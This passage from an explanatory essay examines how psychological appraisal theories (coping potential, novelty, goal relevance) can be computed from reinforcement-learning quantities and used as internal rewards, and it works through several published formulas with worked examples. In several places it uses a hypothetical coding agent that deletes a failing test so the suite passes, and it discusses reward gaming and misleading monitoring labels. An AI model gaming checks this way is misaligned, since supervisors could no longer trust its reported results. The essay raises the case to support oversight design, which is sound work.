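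### Which variables, and how many?

Psychologists don't agree on a list of appraisals, so an engineer can hardly take one as given. Smith and Ellsworth found six dimensions of appraisal, and Scherer and Moors organised their review around five main criteria. Yeo and Ong counted 47 appraisals in the literature and condensed them to 24.

Moors replies that the lists are working hypotheses, and that researchers should add a variable only if it does something the existing ones don't. Social status, for example, affects whether people behave aggressively. If it does so only by giving people more control, control already covers it.

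That rule is sensible, but researchers don't always apply it strictly. Moors, in *The Integrated Theory of Emotional Behavior Follows a Radically Goal-directed Approach*, complains that when the evidence for a variable is inconsistent, researchers often save the hypothesis by splitting the variable. They may divide control into stable and situational control, or distinguish it from power and authority, and make a new prediction for each. Some of these distinctions are real. For instance, an agent may be unable to edit a library that its maintainers could easily fix. But a theory becomes very hard to test if researchers add a variable each time it fails.

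### Moors's goal-directed alternative

Moors now thinks both kinds of appraisal theory share a deeper problem: they are "stimulus-driven", meaning they tie a way of seeing the situation to a fixed response or urge, regardless of what the response would achieve. For example, when people appraise a venomous snake as a threat, fleeing is usually wise, but fleeing from a snake behind glass in a zoo wastes energy.

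Moors suggests that people usually choose by comparing what their options would achieve. Suppose a colleague insults you, and you have a goal of being respected at work. You notice the gap between the insult and that goal, which gives you a second goal of closing the gap. You could shout, joke or walk away. You could also give up the first goal, or reinterpret the insult as a cry for attention. You pick the option with the highest expected utility, which depends on how much you value each outcome and how likely you think it is. All this can happen quickly and unconsciously. The result then starts another cycle.

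The last two options closely resemble distancing and wishful thinking in EMA. But EMA's designers wrote rules that link such strategies to appraisals, while Moors's model compares them with every other option by expected utility.

Emotions have no special role in this model. Moors uses the same mechanism to explain unemotional behaviour, and treats "anger" as a name people give to some of these cycles. In *Emotions as High-Impact Decisions* (2026), Moors describes many such cycles running at once and competing for control.

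Other researchers accept parts of the model but resist dropping emotions. In *Author Reply* (2026), Moors responds to five commentaries and lists Scarantino, Bonard, Pacherie and Prinz as rejecting that conclusion. *Some Reflections on the Goal-Directed Theory of Emotion* agrees that emotional episodes involve decisions, but argues that the model has trouble explaining extreme emotions and "recalcitrant" ones, which persist against a person's own judgement. For example, someone may be terrified of flying while believing that the plane is safe. If all fear came from weighing outcomes, that belief ought to reduce it, so the paper argues that a second mechanism must be involved. Stussi, Sander and colleagues (2026) use the model to study why people seek information, and draw on its overlaps with appraisal theories. One overlap is that noticing a gap between an event and a goal is very close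 to appraising goal congruence.

### Does an engineer need the theory to be true?

An engineer can build a useful appraisal variable even if appraisals don't cause human emotions. The coding agent has a coping potential of 0.4 because someone wrote a formula for it, and the formula will work the same way whatever psychologists conclude about people. The score is useful if it helps predict what this agent will do. The engineer could collect a few hundred failed test runs and check whether the score is better than a simple count of failures at predicting when the agent gives up.

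But part of the case for appraisals was that people would understand them immediately, and that does depend on how well the theory describes humans. A supervisor who sees "coping potential: 0.1" might expect the agent to back off or ask for help, as a person who feels stuck might. That prediction would be shaky even for people, because low coping potential goes with anger as well as fear. The agent might instead delete the failing test. A more literal label, such as "estimated chance that the next fix works", would be safer until someone has tested whether the agent behaves as the term "coping potential" implies.

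Zajonc's objection mostly doesn't apply to machines, because an engineer can check whether the program computes the appraisal before it chooses an action, and whether the choice depends on it. The objection to self-reports doesn't apply if the score comes from the agent's own predictions, but it does if someone asks a language model how it appraises a situation, since the model could repeat scripts it learned from human writing. Appraisal explanations can still be circular. If the engineer calculates coping potential from how many times the agent has retried, the score can't explain why the agent keeps retrying.

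Barrett's objection applies to emotion labels. An engineer who replaces the four scores with "fear" loses detail and uses a word whose meaning is disputed, so showing the scores themselves is better.

The disagreement over which variables to include applies fully to machines, where it could do more harm. Psychologists who leave out a variable explain less of people's behaviour, but an engineer who leaves one out may cause a supervisor to miss something important. Suppose the coding agent cares only about getting the tests to pass and plans to delete the failing one. The plan is relevant to that goal, congruent with it, predictable and well within the agent's power, so all four scores look excellent. A fifth score for compatibility with norms, which some appraisal theorists include, might reveal the problem.

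Whether Moors's objection applies depends on how the agent makes decisions. If a rule makes it ask for help whenever coping potential falls below 0.2, the score is enough to predict what it will do. But if agents choose by comparing options, two of them could give their next fix the same 10% chance of working and have identical coping scores. One might report the problem because it puts a high value on following the user's instructions, while the other deletes the failing test because it values only getting the test to pass. A supervisor would therefore need to see which options each agent considered and how it valued them.

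## Can appraisals be computed from what a learning agent already tracks?

EMA could work out what an event meant for an agent's goals because its builders had written down the goals, the possible actions and the links between them. A reinforcement-learning agent usually has no such description, but it learns by tracking information such as the value of each state or action, the probability of choosing each action, and sometimes a count of past visits or a model of what its actions lead to. Researchers have published formulas that compute appraisals from this information. The formulas are mostly simple, but it is harder to check whether each one measures the appraisal it is named after.

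A delivery robot makes a good test case. It is three steps from a goal worth 10, and its discount factor γ is 0.9. The reward comes on the third step, so the robot discounts it twice and values its position at 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. The first step goes through a door that the robot expects to be open with a probability of 0.95, but the door is shut. The shortest way round takes five steps, which makes the robot's new situation worth 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56. It has received no reward yet, so its temporal-difference error is:

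δ = 0 + 0.9 × 6.56 − 8.1 = −2.20

A common measure of surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened:

surprise = −ln 0.05 = 3.0

An open door would have scored only 0.05. Surprise has no sign, so an unexpected shortcut with the same 5% probability would also score 3.0, although its temporal-difference error would be positive. (The starting value of 8.1 ignores the small risk of a shut door. Allowing for it would lower the value to 7.99 and change the error to −2.09.)

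### Joy and fear as learning signals

Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, proposes that all emotions are manifestations of temporal-difference errors. In this theory, joy is a positive error and distress a negative one, so the shut door produces 2.20 units of distress. Hope and fear are errors that the agent anticipates when it imagines what might happen. In Broekens's example, a mother holding her six-year-old son at the edge of a ravine is afraid because she imagines him falling, while he is unafraid because he doesn't look ahead.

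The argument is mainly that emotions resemble temporal-difference errors. Both respond to changes in a situation, are positive or negative relative to what the individual expected, and affect later behaviour. Broekens also cites evidence that brain areas involved in emotion process reward. This makes the theory plausible, but two things can share these features without being the same. Broekens also excludes some awkward cases by definition. Surprise doesn't count as an emotion because it is neither good nor bad, and rage doesn't because it is a hard-wired response. Broekens thinks a learning machine only simulates emotions, just as a weather simulation simulates rain without producing any, so the theory doesn't imply that the robot feels distress.

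Even within one research group, the formulas have changed. Jacobs, Broekens and Jonker (2014), in *Joy, Distress, Hope, and Fear in Reinforcement Learning*, used these:

joy or distress = [r + V(s') − V(s)] × (1 − P)

hope or fear = V(s)

P is the probability of moving from the old state to the new one. The formula has no discount factor, and its last term gives unlikely events more weight. The shut door would produce a distress of 1.54 × 0.95, or 1.46. Hope is the value of the current state, so the robot's hope is 8.1 before it reaches the door and 6.56 afterwards, and its fear is zero throughout.

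Two years later, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, in *Fear and Hope Emerge from Anticipation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, objected that a state's value averages its good and bad prospects, while people hope for or fear particular events. They had the agent simulate possible futures instead:

fear = the most negative value of (probability of reaching a future state × anticipated error on reaching it)

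Hope is the most positive value of the same product. If the robot is sure to try the door, its fear beforehand is 0.05 × −2.20, or −0.11. Its hope is zero, because an open door and a delivery are no better than it expects. An inspector would therefore see a hope of 8.1 or 0 for the same robot at the same moment.

The later formula is better for inspection because the agent can report which future state produced the fear. But the fear value depends on how the agent searches. Moerland and colleagues tested the formula in a grid with a slippery path beside a cliff. An agent that simulated 100 futures, each four steps long, detected the cliff at every distance they tried. One that looked only two steps ahead sometimes missed it from three or four steps away, as did one that simulated only 15 futures. A fear of zero could therefore mean that the agent is safe or that it hasn't searched enough.

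### From values and counts to appraisals

Joy and fear are names for emotions. Other researchers have used the same kinds of numbers to compute the appraisals that are supposed to come before them. Pedro Sequeira, Francisco Melo and Ana Paiva developed an influential set of four in 2011. In the survey by Moerland and colleagues, their novelty is high when the agent has rarely visited a state, and their control is high when it has visited the state often. Valence depends on the ratio of the current reward to the state's value. Goal relevance falls with distance:

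relevance = 1 / (1 + d)

where d is the estimated number of steps to the goal. The robot's relevance falls from 0.25 to 0.17 when it finds the door shut, although most people would say the door had just become very relevant. Valence is zero both before and after, because the robot gets no reward until it arrives. Novelty and control are close to being opposites, since both depend on how often the agent has been there.

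Not every learning agent tracks this distance, either. Moerland and colleagues point out that it gives Sequeira's agent information that the ordinary agents in the comparison don't have.

*Modeling Cognitive-Affective Processes with Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Broekens and Jokinen, 2023) relies more directly on ordinary learning. Its agent learns q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, and a model of what its actions lead to. Zhang and colleagues use these to compute four of the 14 appraisal checks in Scherer's theory.

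Suddenness is how rarely an action has led to this result:

suddenness ∝ 1 − T̂(s, a, s')

T̂ is the agent's estimate, based on experience, of the probability that action a leads from s to s'. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the builder chooses the scale. For the shut door, the formula gives 0.95.

The next two checks both use Δ, which is the temporal-difference error multiplied by the learning rate α:

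Δ = α × [R + γ max q(s', a') − q(s, a)]

goal relevance ∝ |Δ|

conduciveness = 0.5 + 0.5 × Δ, after limiting Δ to between −1 and 1

R is the reward, max q(s', a') is the value of the best action in the new state, and the bars mean that relevance ignores the sign of Δ. Conduciveness is Scherer's term for goal congruence, and a conduciveness of 0.5 is neutral. With a learning rate of 0.1, Δ for the shut door is −0.22, relevance is 0.22 and conduciveness is 0.39.

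The learning rate controls how far the agent adjusts its values after each experience, and has nothing to do with how bad the door is. But a learning rate of 0.01 would raise conduciveness to 0.49, and a rate of 1 would lower it to 0. Many training programs lower the rate as they go, which would make every event look steadily more neutral. With a learning rate of 0.1, making the delivery worth 100 instead of 10 would also lower conduciveness to 0. An inspector therefore can't compare these scores between two agents, or between two stages of one agent's training, without correcting for settings like the learning rate and the size of the reward.

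Using the temporal-difference error also changes what relevance means. Once an agent fully expects an obstacle, the error is zero, so relevance is zero and conduciveness is neutral. The coding agent's fifth failed test would therefore score as almost irrelevant. This score means that the failure barely changed what the agent expected, and a supervisor would be wrong to conclude from it that the failure doesn't matter to the agent.

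The fourth check, power, covers coping potential:

power ∝ average of q(s', a') − lowest q(s', a')

Both terms range over the actions available in the new state. If there is only one action, or all the actions have the same value, the agent has no power. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a trainee and an expert whose computers both fail during an important task. The trainee can do nothing useful and feels desperate, while the expert can fix the problem but resents losing the time and gets angry.

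Zhang and colleagues left out compatibility with norms because it would require modelling several agents. Broekens thinks most appraisals have an analogue in reinforcement learning, but not those about norms or about who caused an event. These are serious gaps for anyone supervising the coding agent, whose plan to delete a failing test looked excellent on every appraisal except compatibility with norms.

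### Do the scores match people's judgements?

To test the formulas, Zhang and colleagues wrote 11 short stories about people using technology, each meant to suggest one emotion. In the story for fear, someone with no computer skills is taking an online exam when the internet connection fails. They also turned each story into a small decision problem. In the problem for fear, the only action usually leads to a reward but sometimes leads to a problem state, which always leads to a penalty. An agent learned each problem, and the formulas gave four appraisal scores for the key event. A classifier trained on Scherer's published table of emotions and appraisals then converted the scores into emotions.

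In the first experiment, 42 people read seven of the stories and rated how strongly the main character would feel each of seven emotions. The model explained 65% of the variation in the average ratings. People gave happiness, joy and pride high ratings together, and did the same with fear, sadness and shame. In the second experiment, 30 new participants had to match each story with one emotion, and the model explained 92% of the variation in their choices.

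The third experiment was harder because its four stories were about anxiety, despair, irritation and rage, which differ only in suddenness and power. The model explained 29% of the variation in 29 people's ratings, and 62% when they had to choose between the emotions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 29% partly to how similar the ratings were, which left little variation to explain.

The 92% makes these results look like stronger evidence than they are. Zhang and colleagues wrote the stories to fit Scherer's appraisal patterns, then designed the decision problems to fit the stories. They also tuned the classifier to be about as precise as the participants, though not to maximise its fit with their answers. The experiments show that people recognise the emotions Scherer's table associates with these patterns, and that the formulas can produce the patterns in problems built for the purpose.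 They don't show that the formulas would give sensible scores in tasks designed for other purposes, where an inspector would want to use them. The participants were also judging fictional characters rather than reporting their own feelings.

Another limit is that an inspector with only the model's four appraisal scores couldn't tell sadness from anxiety, or fear from despair. Sadness and anxiety both score 0.2 for suddenness, 1 for relevance, 0 for conduciveness and 0 for power. Fear and despair differ only by 0.01 in suddenness. No experiment included both emotions from either pair, so none tested whether participants or the model could tell them apart.

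### Six variables from a grid world

*Appraisal-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (Prasad, Jacob and Ahamed, 2024) computes six appraisals for an agent that moves around a grid, looking for a goal and avoiding obstacles. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses nearly the same formulas.

| Appraisal | Formula | What the symbols mean |
|---|---|---|
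| Motivational relevance | 1 − (D − 1) / [2(w − 1)] | D: steps to the goal along rows and columns; w: width of the grid |
| Goal congruence | 1 − E / √[((n − 1)/2)² + n²] | E: straight-line distance to the goal; n: width of the agent's view |
| Certainty | 1 − H / (1 + H) | H: entropy of the action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely |
| Novelty | K / (1 + K) | K: how far the action probabilities are from being equal (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) |
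| Coping potential | 1 − k / (m + ε) | k: threats in view; m: all threats; ε: a tiny number that prevents division by zero |
| Anticipation | 1 − min(\|r − r̂\|, 1) | r: reward received; r̂: reward predicted |

Suppose the delivery robot works in a 10 × 10 grid, can see an area 7 squares wide, and has the goal three squares straight ahead, beyond the door. Its relevance is 0.89 and its congruence is 0.61. When the door turns out to be shut, neither score changes, because the robot hasn't moved and both distances ignore walls. If the robot correctly predicted that this step would bring no reward, anticipation also stays at 1, so three of the six scores don't change even though the event has a surprise of 3.0.

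Relevance and congruence are separate variables because an event can be highly relevant to an agent's goal and very incongruent with it, as a failed test is for the coding agent. The grid world also loses this distinction. Both scores rise as the agent approaches the goal, so a nearby disaster can't score high on relevance and low on congruence.

Novelty is even odder, because it can fall when the robot enters an unfamiliar room. Suppose that in a familiar room the robot has a 90% chance of going forward and a 5% chance of turning each way. Its certainty is 0.72 and its novelty 0.48. In a strange room, where it doesn't know what to do and picks among the three actions at random, certainty falls to 0.48 and novelty to 0. The formula does measure novelty as the papers define it, as a departure from indifference between actions, but a supervisor who saw a novelty of 0 would probably think the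 robot knew the room well.

Prasad and colleagues describe coping potential as the ratio of visible obstacles to all obstacles, but their equation subtracts that ratio from 1, so coping potential falls as the ratio rises. Their formula for anticipation omits the absolute value of the prediction error, so a disappointing reward would score above 1. The 2026 paper corrects both errors.

Certainty, novelty and anticipation come from the agent's own action probabilities and predictions, so they meet that paper's rule that appraisals should use only quantities the agent already has. The other three are more doubtful, because they need the goal's exact position and the total number of threats, including those the agent can't see. A simulator has this information, but a robot in a real building would have to estimate it, and errors in its estimates would affect the appraisals.

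### Novelty and exploration bonuses

Reinforcement learning agents can get stuck repeating the first decent solution they find. Novelty can help as the basis for an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for visiting states or trying actions that the agent knows little about. Moerland and colleagues note that researchers usually call this approach "optimism in the face of uncertainty". A novelty score used this way is an intrinsic reward, whereas Zhang's suddenness is a readout.

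Some bonuses are based on counts of past visits. Another kind, which the survey labels "curiosity/surprise", measures how much an observation changes the agent's model of the world. Suppose a robot keeps visiting a door that someone opens and shuts at random. Its surprise is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, on every visit. But after a few hundred visits, one more observation hardly changes its estimate that the door is open half the time, so a curiosity bonus fades to almost nothing. Novelty is also low by then because the visit count is high. A robot rewarded for surprise itself would have a reason to keep going back to the door.

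### Coping potential, power and empowerment

The definitions of coping potential differ even more. The survey by Moerland and colleagues lists five versions of control or power. One, by Sequeira and colleagues, depends on how often the agent has visited a state. Another depends on whether obstacles are nearby. A third is high when the agent is close to a state of higher value. A fourth measures how much choosing an action reduces the agent's uncertainty about what will happen next. The fifth, by Williams and colleagues, is the agent's ratio of past successes to failures.

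In *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, Broekens discusses two more measures and calls them "equally plausible". One is the value of the current state minus the value of the next, which is supposed to reflect how complete the agent's learned model is. The other is the difference between the highest and lowest values available in the next state, which reflects freedom of choice.

Empowerment is a related idea from outside appraisal theory. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later observe. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the resulting states:

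empowerment(s) = max I(A; S')

A is the action, S' is the state that follows, and I measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

Suppose the robot at the shut door can start the detour, wait, or go the wrong way. Starting the detour is worth 6.56. Waiting delays it by one step and is worth 5.90, and going the wrong way delays it by two and is worth 5.31. The only threat in the building is a trolley parked in plain view beside the detour. Suppose a second robot is locked in an empty cupboard. None of its three actions moves it or brings it closer to the goal, so each is worth 0, and the trolley is out of sight. Both robots have a record of 95 successful deliveries and 5 failures.

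| Definition | Shut door with a detour | Locked in a cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| Average minus lowest action value (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.61 | 0 |
| Highest minus lowest action value (Broekens) | 1.25 | 0 |
| Share of threats out of view (the 2026 grid-world paper) | 0 | 1 |
| Successes per failure (Williams and colleagues) | 19 | 19 |
| Empowerment, one step ahead | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |

The grid-world formula ranks the two situations in the opposite order from Zhang's formula, Broekens's formula and empowerment, while Williams's formula doesn't distinguish them. The share of threats out of view is a reasonable guide to safety in a grid full of moving obstacles, and so is a record of success for general confidence. But only the formulas in the first two rows use the robot's estimates of how well each action would serve its goal.

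Even those can mislead. Suppose there is also a staircase by the door, and driving down it would be worth −10. The detour is still the robot's best option, but the robot's power under Zhang's formula rises from 0.61 to 11.9 because the average is now much further above the worst option. The formula measures how much the choice of action matters, including how badly the agent could go wrong.

Empowerment has a different weakness, which is that it ignores goals. If the detour led nowhere and the robot could no longer reach its goal, all three actions would be worth 0 and its power would be 0. Its empowerment would still be 1.58 bits, because it could reach three different places. Empowerment is therefore a useful measure of an agent's freedom to act, but it gives little indication of whether the agent can solve its current problem.

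Suppose a supervisor gets an alert whenever coping potential falls below 0.2. Under the grid-world formula, the robot with a good detour triggers the alert and the one in the cupboard doesn't. Under Zhang's formula, the reverse happens. The log has the same label in both cases, so it also needs to include the formula and any settings that affect the result, such as the learning rate, the size of the reward and how far ahead the agent looks.

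## Do agents do better when appraisals are part of their reward?

Adding an appraisal to an agent's reward may lead the agent to pursue high scores even where the appraisal formula is wrong. Designers accept this risk because the added reward sometimes helps agents do better at their original task. This benefit may seem odd, since an agent rewarded only for finding food already has an incentive to look for it, and an extra reward for novelty might distract it.

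### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate two things that reinforcement learning usually treats as one. The designer has a fitness function F, which scores everything an agent does over its lifetime. The agent learns from an internal reward r, which can be different. The optimal reward is the one whose agents achieve the highest fitness on average:

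r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent that learns from r, and E is the average over the environments in which the designer wants it to do well. Finding r* takes two nested searches. Each agent looks for behaviour that earns r, while the designer tries many versions of r and keeps the one that produces the most fitness. The model for this is evolution, which selects for reproduction but produces animals that find eating and exploring rewarding in themselves.

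In one experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps in a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by 1 on each step when it isn't hungry, and drinking adds nothing. But the agent can't eat while thirsty, and after a drink it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 internal rewards, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst.

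The best reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, a thirst penalty of 0.04. Every reward that beat the best purely food-based one had some thirst penalty, but some penalties were so large that the agents kept drinking and didn't eat often enough.

The best reward gives a strange picture of the agent's values. It assigns 0.5 to being neither hungry nor thirsty and 1.0 to being thirsty but not hungry, as if the agent liked being thirsty after a meal. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and chance determines whether it is thirsty a moment later. It can therefore do little to act on this apparent preference, and the search had little reason to get the two numbers right.

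A second experiment put the food in boxes. The agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of the 54,000 rewards searched made a half-open box slightly less unpleasant than other hungry states (−0.01 instead of −0.05). This worked like curiosity, although nobody had written curiosity into the reward. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they had already learned about boxes when the food appeared. Agents with the best food-based reward had to start learning about boxes then.

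### Why a second goal can help

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that internal rewards help because agents are limited. An agent may not look far enough ahead, may not remember where it has been, or may have an inaccurate model of its surroundings, and the right internal reward can partly make up for these limits. They conjecture that an agent without such limits would gain nothing from an internal reward.

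They tested this with a simulated bird that looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. When it eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. In one version, the bird sees a worm only when it is standing on it, and can't remember which corridors it has checked. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, but the internal reward also includes a recency bonus:

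recency bonus = 1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. An action it took on the previous step earns 0, and one it last took ten steps ago earns 0.9. The search for the best weights settled on 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for recency, so the bonus dominates the reward.

With this reward, the bird ate about 75 worms per 1,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate 6, and one that kept track of where it had looked ate 115. The bird rewarded only for worms ate fewer than one per 100,000 steps, far worse than chance. The bonus kept sending the bird to places it hadn't visited lately, so it worked as a crude substitute for memory.

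Sorg and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan, this time letting it see the worm from anywhere. A bird that didn't plan at all acted randomly whatever its reward. At intermediate depths the bonus helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning. The bird never needed to look more than eight steps ahead, so from that depth on, the reward for worms alone was optimal.

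### Appraisals as ingredients

The rewards for thirst and half-open boxes suit only worlds that contain water and boxes. Appraisals might apply more widely, because a designer can define novelty or control in almost any environment. In *Learning by Appraising*, Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2014) tested this idea in several foraging environments with agents that perceived only part of their surroundings. They used the four features they had introduced in 2011 (novelty, goal relevance, control and valence) and searched for the weights that gave each agent the highest fitness.

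The resulting agents did better than standard agents given only the task reward, particularly where limited perception was a problem. This fits Sorg and colleagues' explanation. For example, a predator that can't see distant prey can benefit from a reward for visiting unfamiliar places.

But the comparison favours the appraisal agents. The search could have matched the baseline by putting all the weight on the task reward, so it could hardly produce a worse agent except by chance. Some of the improvement may also come from the extra information about distance that Moerland and colleagues pointed out, whether or not that information has anything to do with emotion.

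Robert Marinier and John Laird built a different kind of appraisal-rewarded agent in Soar, the architecture that also runs EMA. An earlier version uses appraisals from Scherer's theory to find its way through mazes (Marinier, Laird and Lewis, 2009). Its current appraisals make up its emotion, and its mood carries over from earlier emotions. Emotion and mood combine into what Marinier and his colleagues call a feeling. If the agent has to take a detour and its feeling is negative enough, it can give up, so the feeling is a modulator in this version.

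Marinier and Laird then used the feeling as a reward signal for learning. In Marinier (2008), *A Computational Unification of Cognitive Control, Emotion, and Learning*, the integrated system can also set its own learning and exploration rates, as a modulator would. A reward on every step could help a lot in a maze where the goal is 44 moves away.

The mazes also show a risk of using feelings as reward. When the non-learning agent gave up on a solvable maze, its positive and negative feelings were nearly equal. Marinier and colleagues explain that it appraised every move positively because it estimated that it was making progress. An agent that learned from those feelings would be rewarded for apparent progress even on runs that failed.

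The blend of mood and current emotion is also harder to inspect than its parts. Marinier and colleagues found that when they would classify the mood as one emotion and the current emotion as another, the resulting feeling can match a third. To learn why the agent received a certain reward, an engineer would need the separate appraisals and the recent history of the agent's mood.

### New signals or new names?

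Hoey and MacKinnon (2019), in *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit*, argue that this work mostly gives emotional names to familiar learning techniques. They have a rival theory that emotions help people and machines meet shared social expectations, but their criticism doesn't depend on it.

They first argue that the features Sequeira and colleagues used are standard heuristics. A reward for novelty is an ordinary exploration bonus. Uncontrollability, in the 2014 version, is the Bellman error, which is closely related to the temporal-difference error. In a version for several agents, they say, the appraisals directly encoded altruism, so the increase in cooperation was unsurprising. They make the same criticism of Marinier and Laird, whose appraisals include the direction to the goal.

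The learned rewards also don't generalise. Sequeira and colleagues searched for weights separately in each environment. When they looked for a single "universal" reward, the result, according to Hoey and MacKinnon, was the ordinary task reward plus a small exploration bonus that shrinks as the agent learns.

Hoey and MacKinnon also object to grouping Marinier and Laird's agent with the others. In the optimal reward problem, the designer checks each internal reward against an outside measure of fitness. Marinier and Laird's agent learns only from its feelings, and nothing adjusts the blend when good feelings don't match good performance.

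The rewards can be useful even if the first point is right. An exploration bonus helps a forgetful simulated bird find worms whatever the bonus is called. But the first point weakens the case for treating better performance as evidence for appraisal theory, because the same formula would work equally well under another name.

Sequeira and colleagues have a more direct reply, because they also tried leaving appraisal theory out of the design. Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2016), in *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, summarise an experiment that started with basic information, such as how often an agent had visited a state, how valuable an action was and how far away the goal seemed. A genetic program combined these into reward formulas. It tested each formula by how much prey its agents caught, kept the best ones, and recombined or randomly changed the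 rest. Five useful signals emerged:

- the task reward the agent expects from an action
- the action's estimated long-term value
- how good the action is compared with the best one available
- how predictable its result is
- how familiar the state is, the opposite of novelty

The researchers compared these signals with the main appraisal dimensions in psychology only afterwards, and found similarities. They also tested the signals in larger environments based on Pac-Man, where the best combinations did better than the game's own reward.

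This is good evidence that they hadn't picked the signals to favor appraisal theory. But the genetic program could use only the information it received, which included visit counts, and these were bound to produce something like novelty. The signals also match standard quantities in reinforcement learning at least as closely as they match appraisals, as Hoey and MacKinnon would expect. The experiment therefore does little to decide between the two descriptions.

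The Pac-Man test also doesn't fully answer the complaint about generalisation, because the researchers carried the signals over from foraging but searched for new weights. Sorg and colleagues provide a better test, because they carried the weights over too. In one environment, their bird couldn't tell two squares in a dark room apart. With a reward only for worms, it kept going in and out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. In the other environment, a fan blew the bird away from the worm. The bird's model couldn't represent either problem, and in both cases the best route was the long way round.

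The internal reward had a large penalty for places where the model kept making errors and a small bonus for actions the bird had rarely tried. The table shows how many worms the bird ate per 1,000 steps.

| Reward | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Worms only | 14 | 34 |
| Weights tuned for the dark room | 90 | 78 |
| Weights tuned for the fan | 90 | 81 |
| Best agent that goes round the problem | 90 | 83 |

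Each set of weights worked almost as well in the other environment. Sorg and colleagues call this a small and preliminary illustration, and the two environments pose much the same difficulty. Still, learned weights can be useful outside the environment they came from.

The names matter more to someone who wants to inspect the agent. The exploration bonus in the universal reward is a negative weight on control, which rewards the agent for going where its value estimates are still wrong. An engineer might read that weight as meaning that the agent dislikes being in control. The bird's reward does nearly the reverse by penalising places where its model is wrong. Both can be sensible, because it is worth seeking out errors that shrink with practice and avoiding those that never do. But the engineer can learn little from the sign of the weight without knowing which kind of error it applies to,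 and "control" is a poor label for either.

### What happens as agents improve?

If internal rewards compensate for an agent's limits, a more capable agent should need them less. But it would still pursue them, and might do so more effectively.

The evidence for the first part is decent, but an agent can be too limited to use an internal reward, and a small improvement in the agent can then make the reward more valuable. In the planning experiment, there was no benefit at a depth of zero or eight, and the benefit peaked somewhere in between. Sorg and colleagues saw the same thing in a standard task in which an agent swings a two-jointed arm above a line. A bonus for the height of the arm's tip helped at every level of detail they tried except the coarsest, where the agent couldn't represent its situation well enough to use it.

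Capability also depends on the task. Planning eight steps ahead is enough in a grid of nine squares, but a coding agent working on a large program may remain limited in important ways for a long time.

The experiment doesn't test the second part, whether an outdated reward makes a stronger agent do worse. Sorg and colleagues searched for new weights at every planning depth, so the search could drop the recency bonus once it stopped helping. A test would have to give a strong agent the weights found for a weak one.

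As a rough calculation, suppose a designer gives the forgetful bird's weights to a bird that has a perfect memory and can plan how its route will affect its future bonuses. By going straight for the worms, it could eat 115 per 1,000 steps instead of 75. The 40 extra worms would add 40 × 0.147, or about 6, to its internal reward. Suppose it instead varied its route so that it repeated each action every 40 steps rather than every 20. (Five possible actions in each of nine squares allow enough variety for this.) Its recency bonus would rise from 0.95 to 0.975 per step, which over 1,000 steps would add 1,000 × 0.025 × 0.989, or about 25.

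If the bird had to choose between variety and the extra worms, it would earn four times as much reward from variety. A reward that made a forgetful bird look for food could therefore make a cleverer one wander on purpose. The calculation assumes that variety and the extra worms conflict, and it doesn't estimate how often they would. But it shows that the incentive to seek variety can be large when the reward weights come from a weaker agent.

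Not every appraisal reward would have this effect. A novelty bonus based on visit counts fades as the agent learns about its environment, and so does the bonus in the universal reward. The recency bonus never fades, because any action becomes attractive again if the agent avoids it for long enough. Designers can also construct some added rewards so that they leave the agent's best behaviour unchanged.

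Designers can also update the weights as the agent improves. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) developed a method that adjusts the internal reward during the agent's lifetime, using its experience so far. This could remove a bonus that is no longer useful, but only if the designer can measure fitness correctly. Worms are easy to count, but for the coding agent, the obvious measure is how many tests pass. A search using that measure would favour whichever appraisal weights produced the most passes, even if the agent got them by deleting failing tests.

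## When does an appraisal reward become something to game?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, give a formal definition that helps to answer this. They compare the reward a designer cares about with the proxy that trains the agent. Each reward gives an expected total to every policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Call these totals J₁ for the task and J₂ for the proxy. An agent can game the proxy if two of its possible policies, π and π′, satisfy:

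J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy while making the agent worse at its task. For the coding agent, π could be trying to fix the bug, and π′ could be deleting the failing test. Attempted fixes sometimes fail, so the tests pass more often under π′.

Very few proxies are safe under this definition. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can follow any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, the only safe proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the task does and those that score all policies the same. More proxies are safe if the agent has only a limited set of policies. Almost any appraisal added to the reward will change some rankings, so an agent could game it in principle. Whether training leads the agent to do so depends on which appraisal the designer rewards and how.

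### Surprise and expectedness

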